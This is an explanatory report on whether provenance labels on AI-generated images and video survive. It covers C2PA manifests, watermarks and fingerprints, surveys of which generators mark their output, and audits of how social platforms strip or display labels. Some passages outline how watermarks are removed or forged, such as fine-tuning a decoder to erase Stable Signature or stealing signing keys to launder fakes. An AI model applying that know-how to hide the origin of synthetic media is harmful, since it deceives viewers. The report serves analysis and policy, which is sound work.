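# Can provenance labels on AI-generated media survive stripping, laundering and legal enforcement?

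## What provenance labels are and how they can be lost

A provenance label is any mark, visible or machine-readable, that records where a media file came from, including whether AI made or altered it. These labels became more important once AI could generate photographs, video and voices that people mistake for real recordings. Software that looks for traces of AI in unlabelled files has to catch up each time the generators improve. *Content Credentials* (Wersényi and Koech, 2026) describes provenance as a way to avoid this problem, because the producer of a file supplies proof of its history and the viewer no longer has to investigate it.

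The most prominent standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which grew in 2021 out of two earlier projects, one led by Adobe and the other by Microsoft and the BBC. Metadata that follows the standard is known publicly as Content Credentials. IPTC (2026), the standards body for news metadata, lists Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI on the coalition's steering committee, so some of the firms that make image generators and run social platforms also help write the rules. C2PA software reads what somebody chose to record about a picture and checks whether anyone has altered the record or the picture since, but it does not examine the picture for signs of AI.

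### Five kinds of label on one image

Suppose someone asks a commercial image generator for a photograph of a flooded town, crops the result and posts it on a social network, where a stranger sees it on a phone. The generator's maker can label the picture in five ways when it is created.

The simplest provenance label is a visible one, such as a logo or the words "AI-generated" in a corner of the picture. Viewers can read it without software, but anyone can remove it by cropping off that corner. A badge that a platform displays beside a post looks much the same to the viewer, but it isn't part of the file. The platform often adds it after reading a hidden label.

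Plain metadata is text stored in the file alongside the image data. IPTC keeps a standard vocabulary of source types for it. The code "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" marks a picture made wholly by a model, and "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" covers a photograph retouched with an AI tool. Common software can write or delete these fields, and they hold no proof of who filled them in. C2PA (2025) gives this lack of proof as a reason to put the same information inside a signed record.

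That signed record is the manifest. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) includes a sample manifest for a fictional generator, Fabrikam Text2Image. It contains a "created" action, a time (14:30 on 15 March 2026), the software's name and version, and the IPTC code for AI-made media. These fields are no more detailed than plain metadata, but the manifest adds a signature.

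A watermark is a signal in the pixels that people can't notice but a matching detector can read. It holds little data, often just an identifier, but it can survive a screenshot, because a screenshot copies the pixels and drops everything else.

Fingerprinting software calculates a compact description of a picture from its pixels and stores it in a database, leaving the picture unchanged. It then compares unknown pictures with the stored entries, much as a song-recognition service does with music. A company can use the same method to log everything its generator produces.

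The five fare very differently on the way to the stranger's phone:

| Label | Crop in an ordinary editor | Screenshot | Smaller copy made by the platform | What it takes to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Gone if it was in the cropped part | Survives | Survives | Eyes |
| Plain IPTC metadata | Depends on the editor | Gone | Depends on the platform | Any metadata viewer |
| C2PA manifest | Gone, or no longer matches the picture | Gone | Gone or broken, unless the platform signs a new one | A C2PA validator |
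| Watermark | Usually survives a light crop | Usually survives | Usually survives | The matching detector |
| Fingerprint or log | Usually still matches after a light crop | Usually still matches | Usually still matches | Access to the database |

Watermarks and fingerprints usually work, but not always, because both rely on statistical matching. IPTC warns that every current algorithm produces some false positives (unmarked files that a detector reports as marked) and false negatives.

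### How software builds and checks a manifest

The generator's software first writes assertions, which are individual statements about the file. It must include a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hard binding. The hard binding is a cryptographic hash, a short string that the software calculates from the file's bytes. Changing a single bit of the picture produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to build a second picture that yields the same one. Because the manifest normally sits inside the file, the software leaves the manifest's bytes out of the calculation. Otherwise the hash would have to cover itself.

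Next the software hashes each assertion and lists those hashes in a single record, the claim. Then it signs the claim with a private key. In outline:

1. picture hash = H(file bytes, without the manifest)
2. claim = list of H(assertion), one of which contains the picture hash
3. signature = Sign(private key, claim)

A change to any part of this chain can be detected. If someone retouches the picture, it no longer matches the picture hash. If they rewrite the hash or alter the "created by AI" statement, the result no longer matches the claim. If they rewrite the claim as well, it no longer matches the signature, and they would need the generator's private key to produce a valid new one.

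However, C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, puts some assertions in the manifest, such as text that a user typed in, on a separate "gathered" list and does not attribute them to the signer. Later software may also redact some assertions, such as a location, when it builds on an earlier file, but C2PA forbids redacting the action list or the hard binding.

The manifest identifies its signer with a certificate, in the same X.509 format that secure websites use, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds the signing key. Under the current rules, the key belongs to a tool, such as a camera or an image generator. A publisher that wants its own name on a picture adds a separate identity statement with a second certificate. The software should also obtain a time-stamp from an outside authority, because without one the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires.

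To check the picture, a validator recalculates the hashes, tests the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on the C2PA Trust List. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains the results a user may see. "Valid" means the manifest and the picture are intact, though the signer may not be on the list. "Trusted" means the signer is also on the list. "No Content Credentials found" means either that the tool never attached any or that they were lost later.

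The difference between "valid" and "trusted" depends on the list, which companies normally join through a conformance programme that opened in June 2025. By 14 May 2026 the programme had passed 54 products from 31 companies, with others waiting in a queue. A file from an honest tool outside the programme can be rated only "valid", and so can a file from a stranger with an unknown certificate. C2PA says that validation covers the form, integrity and signer of the record, but not whether its contents are true, so neither rating means that what the picture shows is true.

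All this makes a manifest tamper-evident, but not tamper-proof. Changing one pixel of the flooded town image makes the hash check fail, but if someone deletes the whole manifest, the validator reports "none found", as it would for a 2009 photo that never had one. IPTC calls C2PA metadata "removable by design", arguing that many tools have legitimate reasons to remove metadata and that forcing it to persist could harm compatibility and users' control over their files.

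Much stripping happens without malicious intent. Social platforms make copies at several sizes and qualities, and each copy has different bytes from the original even when it looks identical. If a platform carried the old manifest over, its hash would no longer match the file. To keep a valid label, the platform would have to sign a new manifest that declares the resizing, which it can't do without C2PA software.

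### Getting a lost manifest back

The standard addresses stripping with soft binding, which uses a watermark or fingerprint to find a file's manifest after the file has lost it. Before anyone publishes the file showing the flooded town, the generator's software embeds an identifier in it as a watermark and stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository. If a viewer later submits the stripped copy from the social network, a detector reads the identifier and uses it to retrieve the manifest from the repository.

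Attackers can copy a watermark from one picture into another, so C2PA suggests also keeping a fingerprint in the stored manifest. If the submitted picture's fingerprint doesn't match it, somebody has altered the picture or moved the watermark. A picture with no watermark can still be looked up by its fingerprint, but these searches return near matches, and the guidance recommends that a person check the result. The standard never lets a soft binding replace a hard one. A recovered manifest still contains the hash of the original file, which a resized copy can't match, so the link between the copy and the original depends on their resemblance.

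Recovering a stripped manifest can also reveal that someone has replaced it. In one of C2PA's scenarios, Alice films civil unrest and a repository stores her manifest. Years later, Mallory strips the manifest from the video, attaches his own and passes the footage off as recent. A news producer searches with the soft binding, finds Alice's manifest with its earlier time-stamp, and decides not to trust Mallory's.

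A stripped manifest can be recovered only if somebody stored a copy, which is optional, and no central repository exists. Many vendors sell watermarks that only their own detectors can read, and IPTC notes that the standard currently requires a validator to query every registered system in turn. Vendors keep their designs secret because others could reverse-engineer a published one. Adobe did publish its TrustMark system, which IPTC says can guard against accidental loss but not malicious removal.

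For *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Microsoft researchers modelled 60 combinations of manifest, watermark and fingerprint under realistic attacks to see which ones deserve a viewer's confidence. Only 20 reached what they call high-confidence authentication, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. To reach it, a file needs either a manifest that validates and matches the content, or a watermark that leads to such a manifest in outside storage. A fingerprint match alone is not enough, and the researchers would reserve fingerprints for forensic specialists. That seems sensible, though it leaves ordinary viewers with no answer for many files.

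### Four failures

The stranger with the phone may see no truthful label for four quite different reasons.

A file may lack a label because it was never marked. C2PA is an opt-in standard, and someone who runs a generator at home may not want to opt in. *Content Credentials* (2025), which the American NSA wrote with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, predicts that detection software will remain necessary because not everyone who makes or shares media will disclose its origins. Soft bindings can't help with an unmarked file because the repository has no manifest for it.

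A mark can also be stripped, whether by a careless export, a platform's resizing or someone's deliberate effort. A soft binding deals with careless stripping far better than with deliberate stripping, since a determined remover will try to remove the watermark too.

A mark can also survive and still do no good if nobody reads or shows it. Web browsers don't display Content Credentials by default, so a viewer needs a plug-in or a site that shows them. LinkedIn puts a "cr" pin on pictures with valid credentials, and clicking it brings up details such as the tool and the signer. But IPTC found that the copy LinkedIn displays has lost its C2PA metadata, so viewers can't check the pin with an independent validator.

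The last failure is a false mark. Anyone who steals a signing key can forge a convincing manifest for any file. Laundering is the broader practice of passing a synthetic file through steps that remove its AI label or give it a credential that makes it look authentic, and weaknesses in C2PA products have given launderers opportunities to do this. An accurate label can also mislead. Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) describes a scenario from the Microsoft report in which an attacker takes a genuine photograph, makes a small edit with an AI tool and attaches credentials that correctly record the use of AI. The credentials then give people a reason to doubt a picture that was substantially real.

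These failures need different fixes from different people. Only the makers of generators can mark a file when it is created. Platforms decide whether marks survive and whether anyone sees them, and whoever manages the keys and the trust list is responsible for dealing with false marks. Someone viewing the file on a phone, however, can't tell whether it was never marked, its mark was stripped, or its label wasn't read.

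### Who wants the label to stay

A removable label works well enough for a photojournalist whose camera signs her pictures, because she wants to keep it. The label helps her sell and defend her work, so she has good reason to choose editing software that preserves it. If a platform strips it, she can produce the original file.

Anyone using an AI-generated image to deceive has reason to remove its "AI-made" label, and can easily do so by taking a screenshot. People who make AI pictures without meaning to deceive will mostly leave the label alone, so labels are most likely to survive on the images where they matter least. Deceivers also have reason to forge camera credentials, and a defence against removing labels does little to prevent such forgery, or vice versa.

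In news publishing, stripping provenance metadata can be part of good practice. News organisations need to protect sources, and redaction tools are still patchy, so IPTC recommends "clean slate stamping", in which the publisher strips all existing C2PA metadata and then signs a new manifest containing only the facts it is willing to vouch for.

### What a missing label means

Guidance on how to treat media with missing labels varies. C2PA tells organisations to treat files without credentials cautiously. In its general explainer, C2PA says "Maybe" when asked whether to distrust such media, and adds that nobody should judge a file purely on whether it has credentials. The NSA and its partners write that missing provenance should not automatically make media less trustworthy, because people withhold it for privacy and other legitimate reasons. IPTC hopes that a missing label will one day be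 a warning in itself.

Some arithmetic helps to settle what absence can mean. The figures here are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose generators mark 80% of synthetic items, 50% of those marks survive upload, and platforms show a label on 60% of the survivors. The share of synthetic items that reach viewers with a label is then

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.24

or 24%. None of the three rates looks disastrous alone, yet about three synthetic items in four arrive bare. Perfect marking at the source would lift the result only to 30%. Perfect survival would lift it to 48%, because survival is the weakest link in this example.

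Suppose that half the items in a feed are synthetic and that no genuine item wrongly gets an AI label. Out of 100 items, viewers see 12 synthetic ones with a label, 38 synthetic ones without, and 50 genuine ones. An unlabelled item is therefore synthetic in 38 cases out of 88, or 43%. That is close to the 50% chance before the viewer checked for a label, so a missing label tells them very little. If all three rates were 95%, the figure would drop to about 12%, and a missing label would be useful evidence, though not proof, that an item is genuine.

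Averages also overstate how well labels work against deceivers, who don't behave like the average user. If deceivers pick generators that mark only 40% of output and scrub the files so that 10% of marks survive, and platforms still display 60% of the remaining marks, then 2.4% of the deceivers' items reach viewers with a label.

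## Image generators that do and do not mark their output

Anyone who wants an unlabelled fake can use a generator that never marks its output, which leaves no label to strip. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 image generators and found machine-readable marking in only 19.

### The survey of fifty generators

The researchers, all at Maastricht University, looked for popular services of several kinds. Ten were free tools from companies that run their own models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney. Thirty came from the top results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and Apple's App Store. Half of those thirty openly used another company's model, and the other half sold a model under their own brand without saying where it came from. The last ten ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models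 and let visitors try them.

The researchers requested at least two pictures from each service, one of a PhD student and one "deep fake photograph" of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a service refused to draw Trump, they asked for the river Maas flooding Maastricht. They then read each file's metadata, ran C2PA's verification tool and tried the two watermark detectors they could obtain, one from Google and one from an open-source library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use. A service passed if the researchers detected a mark or if its documentation described one.

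| Kind of service | Tested | Some marking | Of those, marking on only some images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company running its own model | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| App openly using another company's model | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| App that doesn't disclose its model | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 19 | 5 |

The paper's abstract calls the watermarking of the 19 services (38%) "adequate", which is generous. Five of them marked only some of their images, and excluding those lowers the figure to 28%. Six of the 19 relied entirely on plain metadata, and the researchers doubt that most of the techniques they found would count as robust under European law.

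Other errors would make the survey undercount the services that mark their images. The test would have missed any watermark with a secret detector, and a few services had no download button, so their images had to be saved another way, which may have destroyed the metadata. The survey also counts services rather than images, so ChatGPT counts the same as an obscure phone app. Because the big companies were the most likely to mark their images, the marked share of all AI images was probably above 38%.

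Visible labels were even rarer. Only four services automatically put one on the deepfake picture. Another five left the choice to the user or labelled only the output of the free version. Several small companies in effect used the label to sell subscriptions that removed it.

Large companies have their own reasons to mark the images their generators produce. Many also run a social platform or search engine, and Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that they want to keep synthetic images out of their feeds and future training data. Small app developers don't have these concerns, and their customers may prefer images with no sign of AI.

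The nearest thing to a later count is Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, which covers detectors. Indicator, an investigative outlet, and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined thirteen companies in August 2026, after laws in California and the European Union had begun to require such tools. Seven companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector, though they may still mark their images. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

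### What the large companies attach

Several of the biggest companies now mark far more than they did in 2025. The evidence is not equally fresh for all of them.

| Company | C2PA credentials on images | Watermark on images | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | SynthID | November 2026 |
| Google | Yes | SynthID | March to summer 2026 |
| Meta | None seen | Content Seal, in Muse Image | March and July 2026 |
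| Adobe | Yes | Not stated | August 2026 |
| Microsoft | Yes, in Bing Image Creator | None found | 2025 |
| xAI | No, plain metadata only | None found | 2025 |
| Midjourney | None found | None known | August 2026 |
| Black Forest Labs | Yes, on its own service | Optional | August 2026 |

OpenAI began attaching C2PA credentials to images from its DALL·E 3 model in 2024. On 19 May 2026, it announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that it would also embed SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, as a backup in case the C2PA metadata is lost. It started with images from ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API, which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models. It added SynthID to audio on 31 July. OpenAI has discontinued its video generator, Sora.

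OpenAI does not mark images from API models that it is about to retire, including gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5, and coverage varies for customers who use its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The marks indicate that an OpenAI tool processed a file, but not how much of it the tool made, so a real photograph retouched in ChatGPT can test positive just as a fully generated image does.

Google puts SynthID into images, video and audio from its own tools. It also uses C2PA, and Indicator's March 2026 audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found that Google applied these credentials more consistently than it had the previous October. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as SynthID partners, but the public does not yet have a common detector. According to EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification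 service of the European Broadcasting Union, Google's checker recognised only Google's output in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI's tool looks only for OpenAI's marks.

Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet Indicator's March audit found that the company did not seem to add Content Credentials to images or videos from meta.ai. Meta AI's images instead carried the plain IPTC code for AI-made media, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. In July, Meta released a new generator, Muse Image, with a stronger mark, an invisible watermark called Content Seal. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) that the watermark survives cropping, compression and screenshots. Reuters tested 40 Muse Image pictures. Meta's detector verified all the originals but missed 55% of them after reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta replied that the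 detector was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.

When Meta launched Muse Image, it said only that it planned to extend Content Seal to video. Meta's *Video Invisible Watermarking at Scale* (2025) had already explained how the company learned to watermark videos in bulk on ordinary processors.

Adobe attaches C2PA metadata whenever someone uses one of its qualifying generative tools, and users can't turn the metadata off. It can include the application, the model, the date and whether AI made the whole file or changed part of it, which is more than a SynthID result shows. Adobe doesn't automatically add a visible label.

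The best evidence on Microsoft and xAI is still the 2025 survey, which found C2PA credentials on images from Bing Image Creator but only plain metadata on xAI's. Both companies have since become subject to the new laws and may well have changed their practices.

### Midjourney

Midjourney is the most prominent service on which outside testers have found neither credentials nor a known watermark. ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe's Article 50* (2026) collects three checks from that year. In February, C2PA Viewer, a provenance service's publication, reported that Midjourney's images had no C2PA credentials. In July, Lumethic, another such publication, found neither a manifest nor a known invisible watermark in version 8's images. The news site Tech Times found the same on 2 August, the day California's law took effect, and reported that OpenAI, Google,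 Adobe, Meta and Stability AI use C2PA credentials or SynthID.

This is awkward for Midjourney, which belongs to the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes Content Credentials. IPTC's *Midjourney and Shutterstock AI sign up* had also announced earlier that Midjourney and Shutterstock would embed IPTC's marker for AI-made pictures. Rijsbosch and colleagues did find AI-related metadata in the output of Midjourney's version 6.1.

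The 2025 and 2026 findings are compatible. A plain metadata field is neither a C2PA manifest nor a watermark, so Midjourney could still be writing one and fail all three later checks. It could also be using a private watermark that only the company can read. "Reported to carry neither credentials nor a known watermark" is therefore a fairer description than "unmarked", and ComplexDiscovery cautions that a reported absence doesn't establish a breach of the law. The distinction helps viewers very little, because neither the metadata field nor a private watermark is likely to reach them in readable form.

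All three checks are also several months old. Systems already on the European market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, which gave Midjourney a strong reason to change after August, but it is unclear whether it did.

### Open-weight models

A law or a decision by the company could get every Midjourney picture marked, because they all come from the company's own servers. Marking is harder to ensure with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model at home.

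Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, marks images generated on its hosted service. After the model finishes a picture, a separate program attaches a signed manifest and optionally adds a watermark. FLUX.1 [dev] and FLUX.1 [schnell] also run on other people's computers, where none of this happens. Black Forest Labs' *C2PA and Content Credentials in FLUX outputs* (2026) makes those who deploy the models responsible for any marking the law requires, and the company doesn't let them use its certificate. Their images stay unsigned unless they get their own certificate and set up signing software.

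Developers can release a watermarking program with a model's weights, but it usually runs after the model has made the picture, and whoever runs the model can delete that step. The mark often goes missing without anyone acting in bad faith. Maastricht researchers tested for watermarks from an open-source library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs both use. They found no mark in pictures from any of five popular Stable Diffusion and FLUX models that they ran through Hugging Face's own test windows.

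Moving the watermark earlier in the process doesn't necessarily help. Diffusion image generators start from random noise and refine it into a picture, and one technique hides a pattern in that starting noise. This works well when the generator runs on a company's servers, because the company supplies the noise. But a user who runs the generator at home can use software that starts from ordinary noise instead.

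The remaining option is to train the watermark into the model's weights, so that there is no separate step to delete. Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues showed in 2021 that if developers put a hidden fingerprint in the training pictures, the model's own pictures will contain it too. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues published Stable Signature in 2023, with Meta's involvement. It takes less computation because it alters a finished model. It changes the decoder, the last part of many diffusion models, which turns a compressed representation into pixels. Developers first train a program to read hidden bits from pictures. They then retrain the decoder until that program can recover one fixed string of bits from every picture the decoder produces, while keeping the pictures close to what the original decoder would have produced.

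Such a mark should survive when people fine-tune a model (train it further on new material) to teach it a new drawing style, because they usually adjust the network that comes before the decoder. Someone who wants to remove the mark can retrain the decoder itself. The Stable Signature team reported that this damaged the pictures, but *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) described a fine-tuning attack that removed the watermark and preserved visual quality. A user may also be able to swap in an unmarked decoder made for the same model. Either method takes more skill than deleting a line of code, but one person can do it and upload the unmarked weights for everyone else.

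WITNESS urged the drafters of the EU's code of practice to keep a measure on marking open-weight models. It proposed that developers mark models during training, that people who fine-tune them preserve the mark where they can, and that hosting sites make sure the models they distribute carry one. Without such a measure, it argued, private users of open-weight models, including people who deliberately spread disinformation, would have no duty to mark anything.

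The evidence on fine-tuning suggests that determined people in that group would get round the measure anyway. It would have more effect on the many small apps that build on somebody else's model and neglect to mark their output, because their pictures would carry a watermark by default. It wouldn't affect weights already in circulation. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face when the Maastricht researchers drew their sample, and existing copies will keep making unmarked pictures whatever its successors contain.

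## What social media platforms do with the labels on uploaded files

A generator's mark helps viewers only if the platform that receives the file reads it and shows a label. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested this with a single video. In October 2025, reporters made a clip with Sora, which OpenAI had just released as an app, and confirmed that the clip carried Content Credentials. The manifest named Sora, listed OpenAI as the issuer and recorded the use of generative AI. They then posted the clip on eight large platforms with the default settings.

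All eight platforms stripped the credentials, and none gave users another way to see them. Seven gave no sign that the video was fake. YouTube added the words "Altered or synthetic content" to the clip's description, which viewers see only if they click on it. The note didn't mention AI.

One clip can't show how often platforms fail, and some of the companies tested hadn't promised to label AI video. TikTok and LinkedIn had announced in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to do so, but Meta and Pinterest had promised only to label images, and Snapchat had no apparent connection with the standard. Stripping the credentials is harder to excuse, since Google, Meta and LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, all help to run the coalition behind the standard. A Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that adoption would take time.

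Stripping the manifest also keeps it from other platforms. Even if a platform labels the post before discarding it, anyone who downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere uploads a file with no manifest.

### How many marked files get a label

Indicator ran a much bigger test in the same month, publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly missed files from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings, and told Indicator that labelling would improve over time.

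Labelling had improved, except on Instagram, by Indicator's second audit in March 2026. Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled two thirds of them, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Whether a post was labelled depended on the generator, the platform and the device Indicator used to upload it.

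The latest audit is *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). On 21 September 2026, the researchers asked ten popular AI tools for a photorealistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only one of the two, which left 17 files, 15 of which carried a machine-readable mark that the researchers could detect. They posted the files from an empty account on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%.

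| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The two columns don't measure quite the same thing, because the second covers seven more generators and far fewer files. But Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% is too large to be due to chance in a small sample. Something changed over the summer, either at Instagram or in the files that generators produce.

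The pattern of misses in September is odd. Only files from Google's Gemini got a label on every platform. TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files, although they carried valid C2PA manifests and TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata. YouTube missed OpenAI's video too, though it had labelled everything from OpenAI in the March audit. X labelled files from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway but none from Adobe, Meta AI or CapCut. YouTube also labelled a Luma video that had only a visible watermark, perhaps because of an internal detection system it introduced in May.

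Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts where they could and checked them again. Most of the original marks were gone, except for the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote its AI label into the downloaded file, both as plain metadata and as a C2PA manifest. A year earlier, TikTok had stripped the marks from the Sora clip and shown no label.

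### One code in two places

Some of the misses in the March audit had nothing to do with stripping or bad faith. OpenAI, Google and Meta all described their pictures with the same IPTC vocabulary. They put it in different places, though, and each platform looked in only some of them. IPTC worked out from the audit which platform was reading what:

| Generator | Where the AI code sits | Instagram | LinkedIn | Pinterest |
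|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Inside a C2PA manifest | Not read | Read | Read |
| Google | Inside a C2PA manifest with a more complex structure | Not read | Read | Not read |
| Meta AI | In a plain IPTC field | Read, for some images | Not read | Read |

Instagram apparently checked the plain field and ignored C2PA, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest checked both, but its software could handle only the simpler C2PA manifests that OpenAI wrote. Google and OpenAI were using different versions of the C2PA specification, so a platform that supported C2PA could still miss the labels from one of the standard's biggest users.

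This mismatch accounts for the tie between LinkedIn and Pinterest at the top of the audit. Each recognised two of the three generators, though not the same two. If Indicator posted similar numbers of files from each generator, both platforms would score 67% without missing any file from a generator they recognised. Instagram recognised one generator, so it should have labelled about 35 of the 105 files. It labelled only 15, so it must also have missed many images that carried the field it reads.

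IPTC recommends that generators write the code in both places, which takes little work and would have fixed most of the gaps in the table. Some generators may have started doing so since. In the September test, the files from OpenAI, Gemini and Grok carried both valid C2PA manifests and AI signals that an ordinary metadata viewer could show. Instagram labelled all of them, but it could have relied on either, so the test doesn't show whether Instagram has started to read C2PA.

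### Fakes in ordinary feeds

Upload tests use files straight from the generator, with their marks intact. People who post fakes may have used an unmarked generator or passed the file through other apps first. To see what happens to those posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms at the end of August 2026 for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and for a few AI-related terms such as "deepfake". They collected 10,722 recent posts, and three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500 by hand.

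Of the 400 sampled posts from the news and politics searches, 43 were deepfakes in the broad sense of EU law, which covers realistic generated or manipulated content that viewers could take for genuine. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had an AI label from the platform's labelling system, whether applied by the creator or the platform. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The deepfakes in the whole sample, including those from the AI-related searches, had a median of 160,000 views.

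The researchers called a post synthetic only when they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they had judged real or unclear turned out to carry an AI label. The 33% therefore covers only fakes that a careful person can spot, and the rate for other fakes is unknown.

Labels were much more common on posts that the researchers found by searching for AI terms. Creators who write "madewithai" in a caption presumably don't mind a label and have no reason to strip provenance data from the file. This fits the suspicion that labels survive mainly on the posts that least need them, although the caption might also prompt the platform to check the post more closely.

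Platforms still rely on creators for much of the labelling. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require people to declare some kinds of realistic AI content, while X makes this optional. In the full set of posts, creators added 42% of the AI labels on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok. Their share was markedly higher in 2025, when audits by the research group AI Forensics, which Rijsbosch and colleagues review, found that creators supplied most labels. In one of those audits, of automated accounts on TikTok, the platform itself had labelled 1% of posts.

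Viewers may not see a label even when a post has one. Only 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's appeared directly on the post. Viewers had to open the description to find the rest, just as they did with the Sora clip on YouTube. TikTok and X showed all of their labels directly on the post.

Advertising looks worse, though the evidence needs more caution. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by Resemble AI, which sells software for detecting synthetic media. The company ran its own detector on 37,768 images and videos from Facebook and Instagram ads and flagged 3,379 as AI-made or manipulated. Two of those had ad text that mentioned AI. Resemble has a commercial interest in a high count, and its detector will have missed some AI-made files and wrongly flagged others. The company also checked 971 files for provenance metadata,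 a test that doesn't depend on the detector, and found none. But the files came from Meta's public ad archive and had already been through Meta's systems, so the check doesn't show whether they had metadata when advertisers uploaded them.

### Why upload systems drop metadata

Platforms usually strip labels by default, because resizing and compressing an upload discards its metadata unless an engineer has written code to copy it. Copying is enough to keep a plain IPTC field, but to keep a valid C2PA manifest the platform has to sign a new one.

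Platforms also have a reason to keep files small. A 20-kilobyte manifest makes a 100-kilobyte picture a fifth larger, and the platform pays to send the extra bytes to every phone that loads the picture, although hardly anyone will inspect them. This is a weak argument for destroying the manifest, because the platform could store one copy and send it only to people who ask for it.

The privacy argument for deleting metadata is much stronger. Phones can record a photo's location in its metadata, and people who post photos taken at home may not realise they are also publishing their address. A platform that deletes all metadata by default protects users who don't know it exists.

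Content Credentials can make this problem worse. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that cameras and editing programs using the standard can automatically record details about a file's creator and the precise location where it was made. C2PA intends this information to be optional and lets people redact some of it. But it acknowledges in its own harms assessment that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases, and that malicious actors, possibly including states, could abuse the system. A platform that discards the whole record may therefore protect someone who has filmed soldiers at a checkpoint.

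None of this gives platforms much reason to delete the statement that AI made a picture. A wholly generated image has no camera location to protect, and "made by AI" identifies nobody. A platform can remove the coordinates from plain metadata and keep the AI code. Removing parts of a signed manifest is harder, but the platform can read the manifest, discard it and sign a new one that contains only the AI statement. IPTC recommends much the same procedure to news publishers who need to protect their sources. TikTok's downloads suggest that a platform with an enormous volume of uploads can do this too.

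With the new manifest, later viewers can't see the editing history or check the generator's signature themselves, so they have to trust the platform's reading of the original. Deciding what to keep is harder for real photographs, because a photojournalist may want her name and location preserved while another user wants both removed. Platforms could ask each user, but at present most decide for everyone. From 2027, California will forbid large platforms to strip provenance data, and China and India already place labelling duties on platforms.

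Manifests are rare even on websites that don't handle so many uploads. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that the organisation's crawler had analysed 6,845 images by 1 July 2026 and found a C2PA manifest in 15 of them, or 0.22%. The images with manifests came mostly from news publishers, including The Astana Times, The Kathmandu Post and Japan's Livedoor News. Four came from IPTC's own site, and without them the share is 0.16%. IPTC doesn't say how it chose the sites, so the figure can't be generalised to the whole web, and it doesn't directly measure social media.

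Of the 15 manifests, 13 were valid. Of the other two, one had an expired certificate and one no longer matched its picture, which typically happens when a content delivery network (servers that keep copies of a site close to its readers) recompresses the image. Stripped and unsigned images look the same in the crawl, so the 0.22% reflects both low adoption and frequent stripping, in unknown proportions. OpenAI had signed six of the 15 images, more than any other organisation, so some of them are AI pictures rather than authenticated news photographs.

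### Real photographs with AI labels

Platforms that read the marks more diligently can mislead viewers about real photographs. In spring 2024, Meta began putting the words "Made with AI" on Facebook and Instagram posts whose files contained standard AI signals. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs they had only retouched. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker et al., 2025) reports that Meta hurriedly changed the wording to "AI info" after the backlash.

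The signals may have been accurate, since editing programs can record that someone used an AI tool to remove a speck of dust or a stray passer-by. But Meta's original label did not distinguish a retouched photo from a fabricated one. "AI info" no longer implies that the photographer fabricated the picture, but viewers also learn less from it when the picture is a fabrication.

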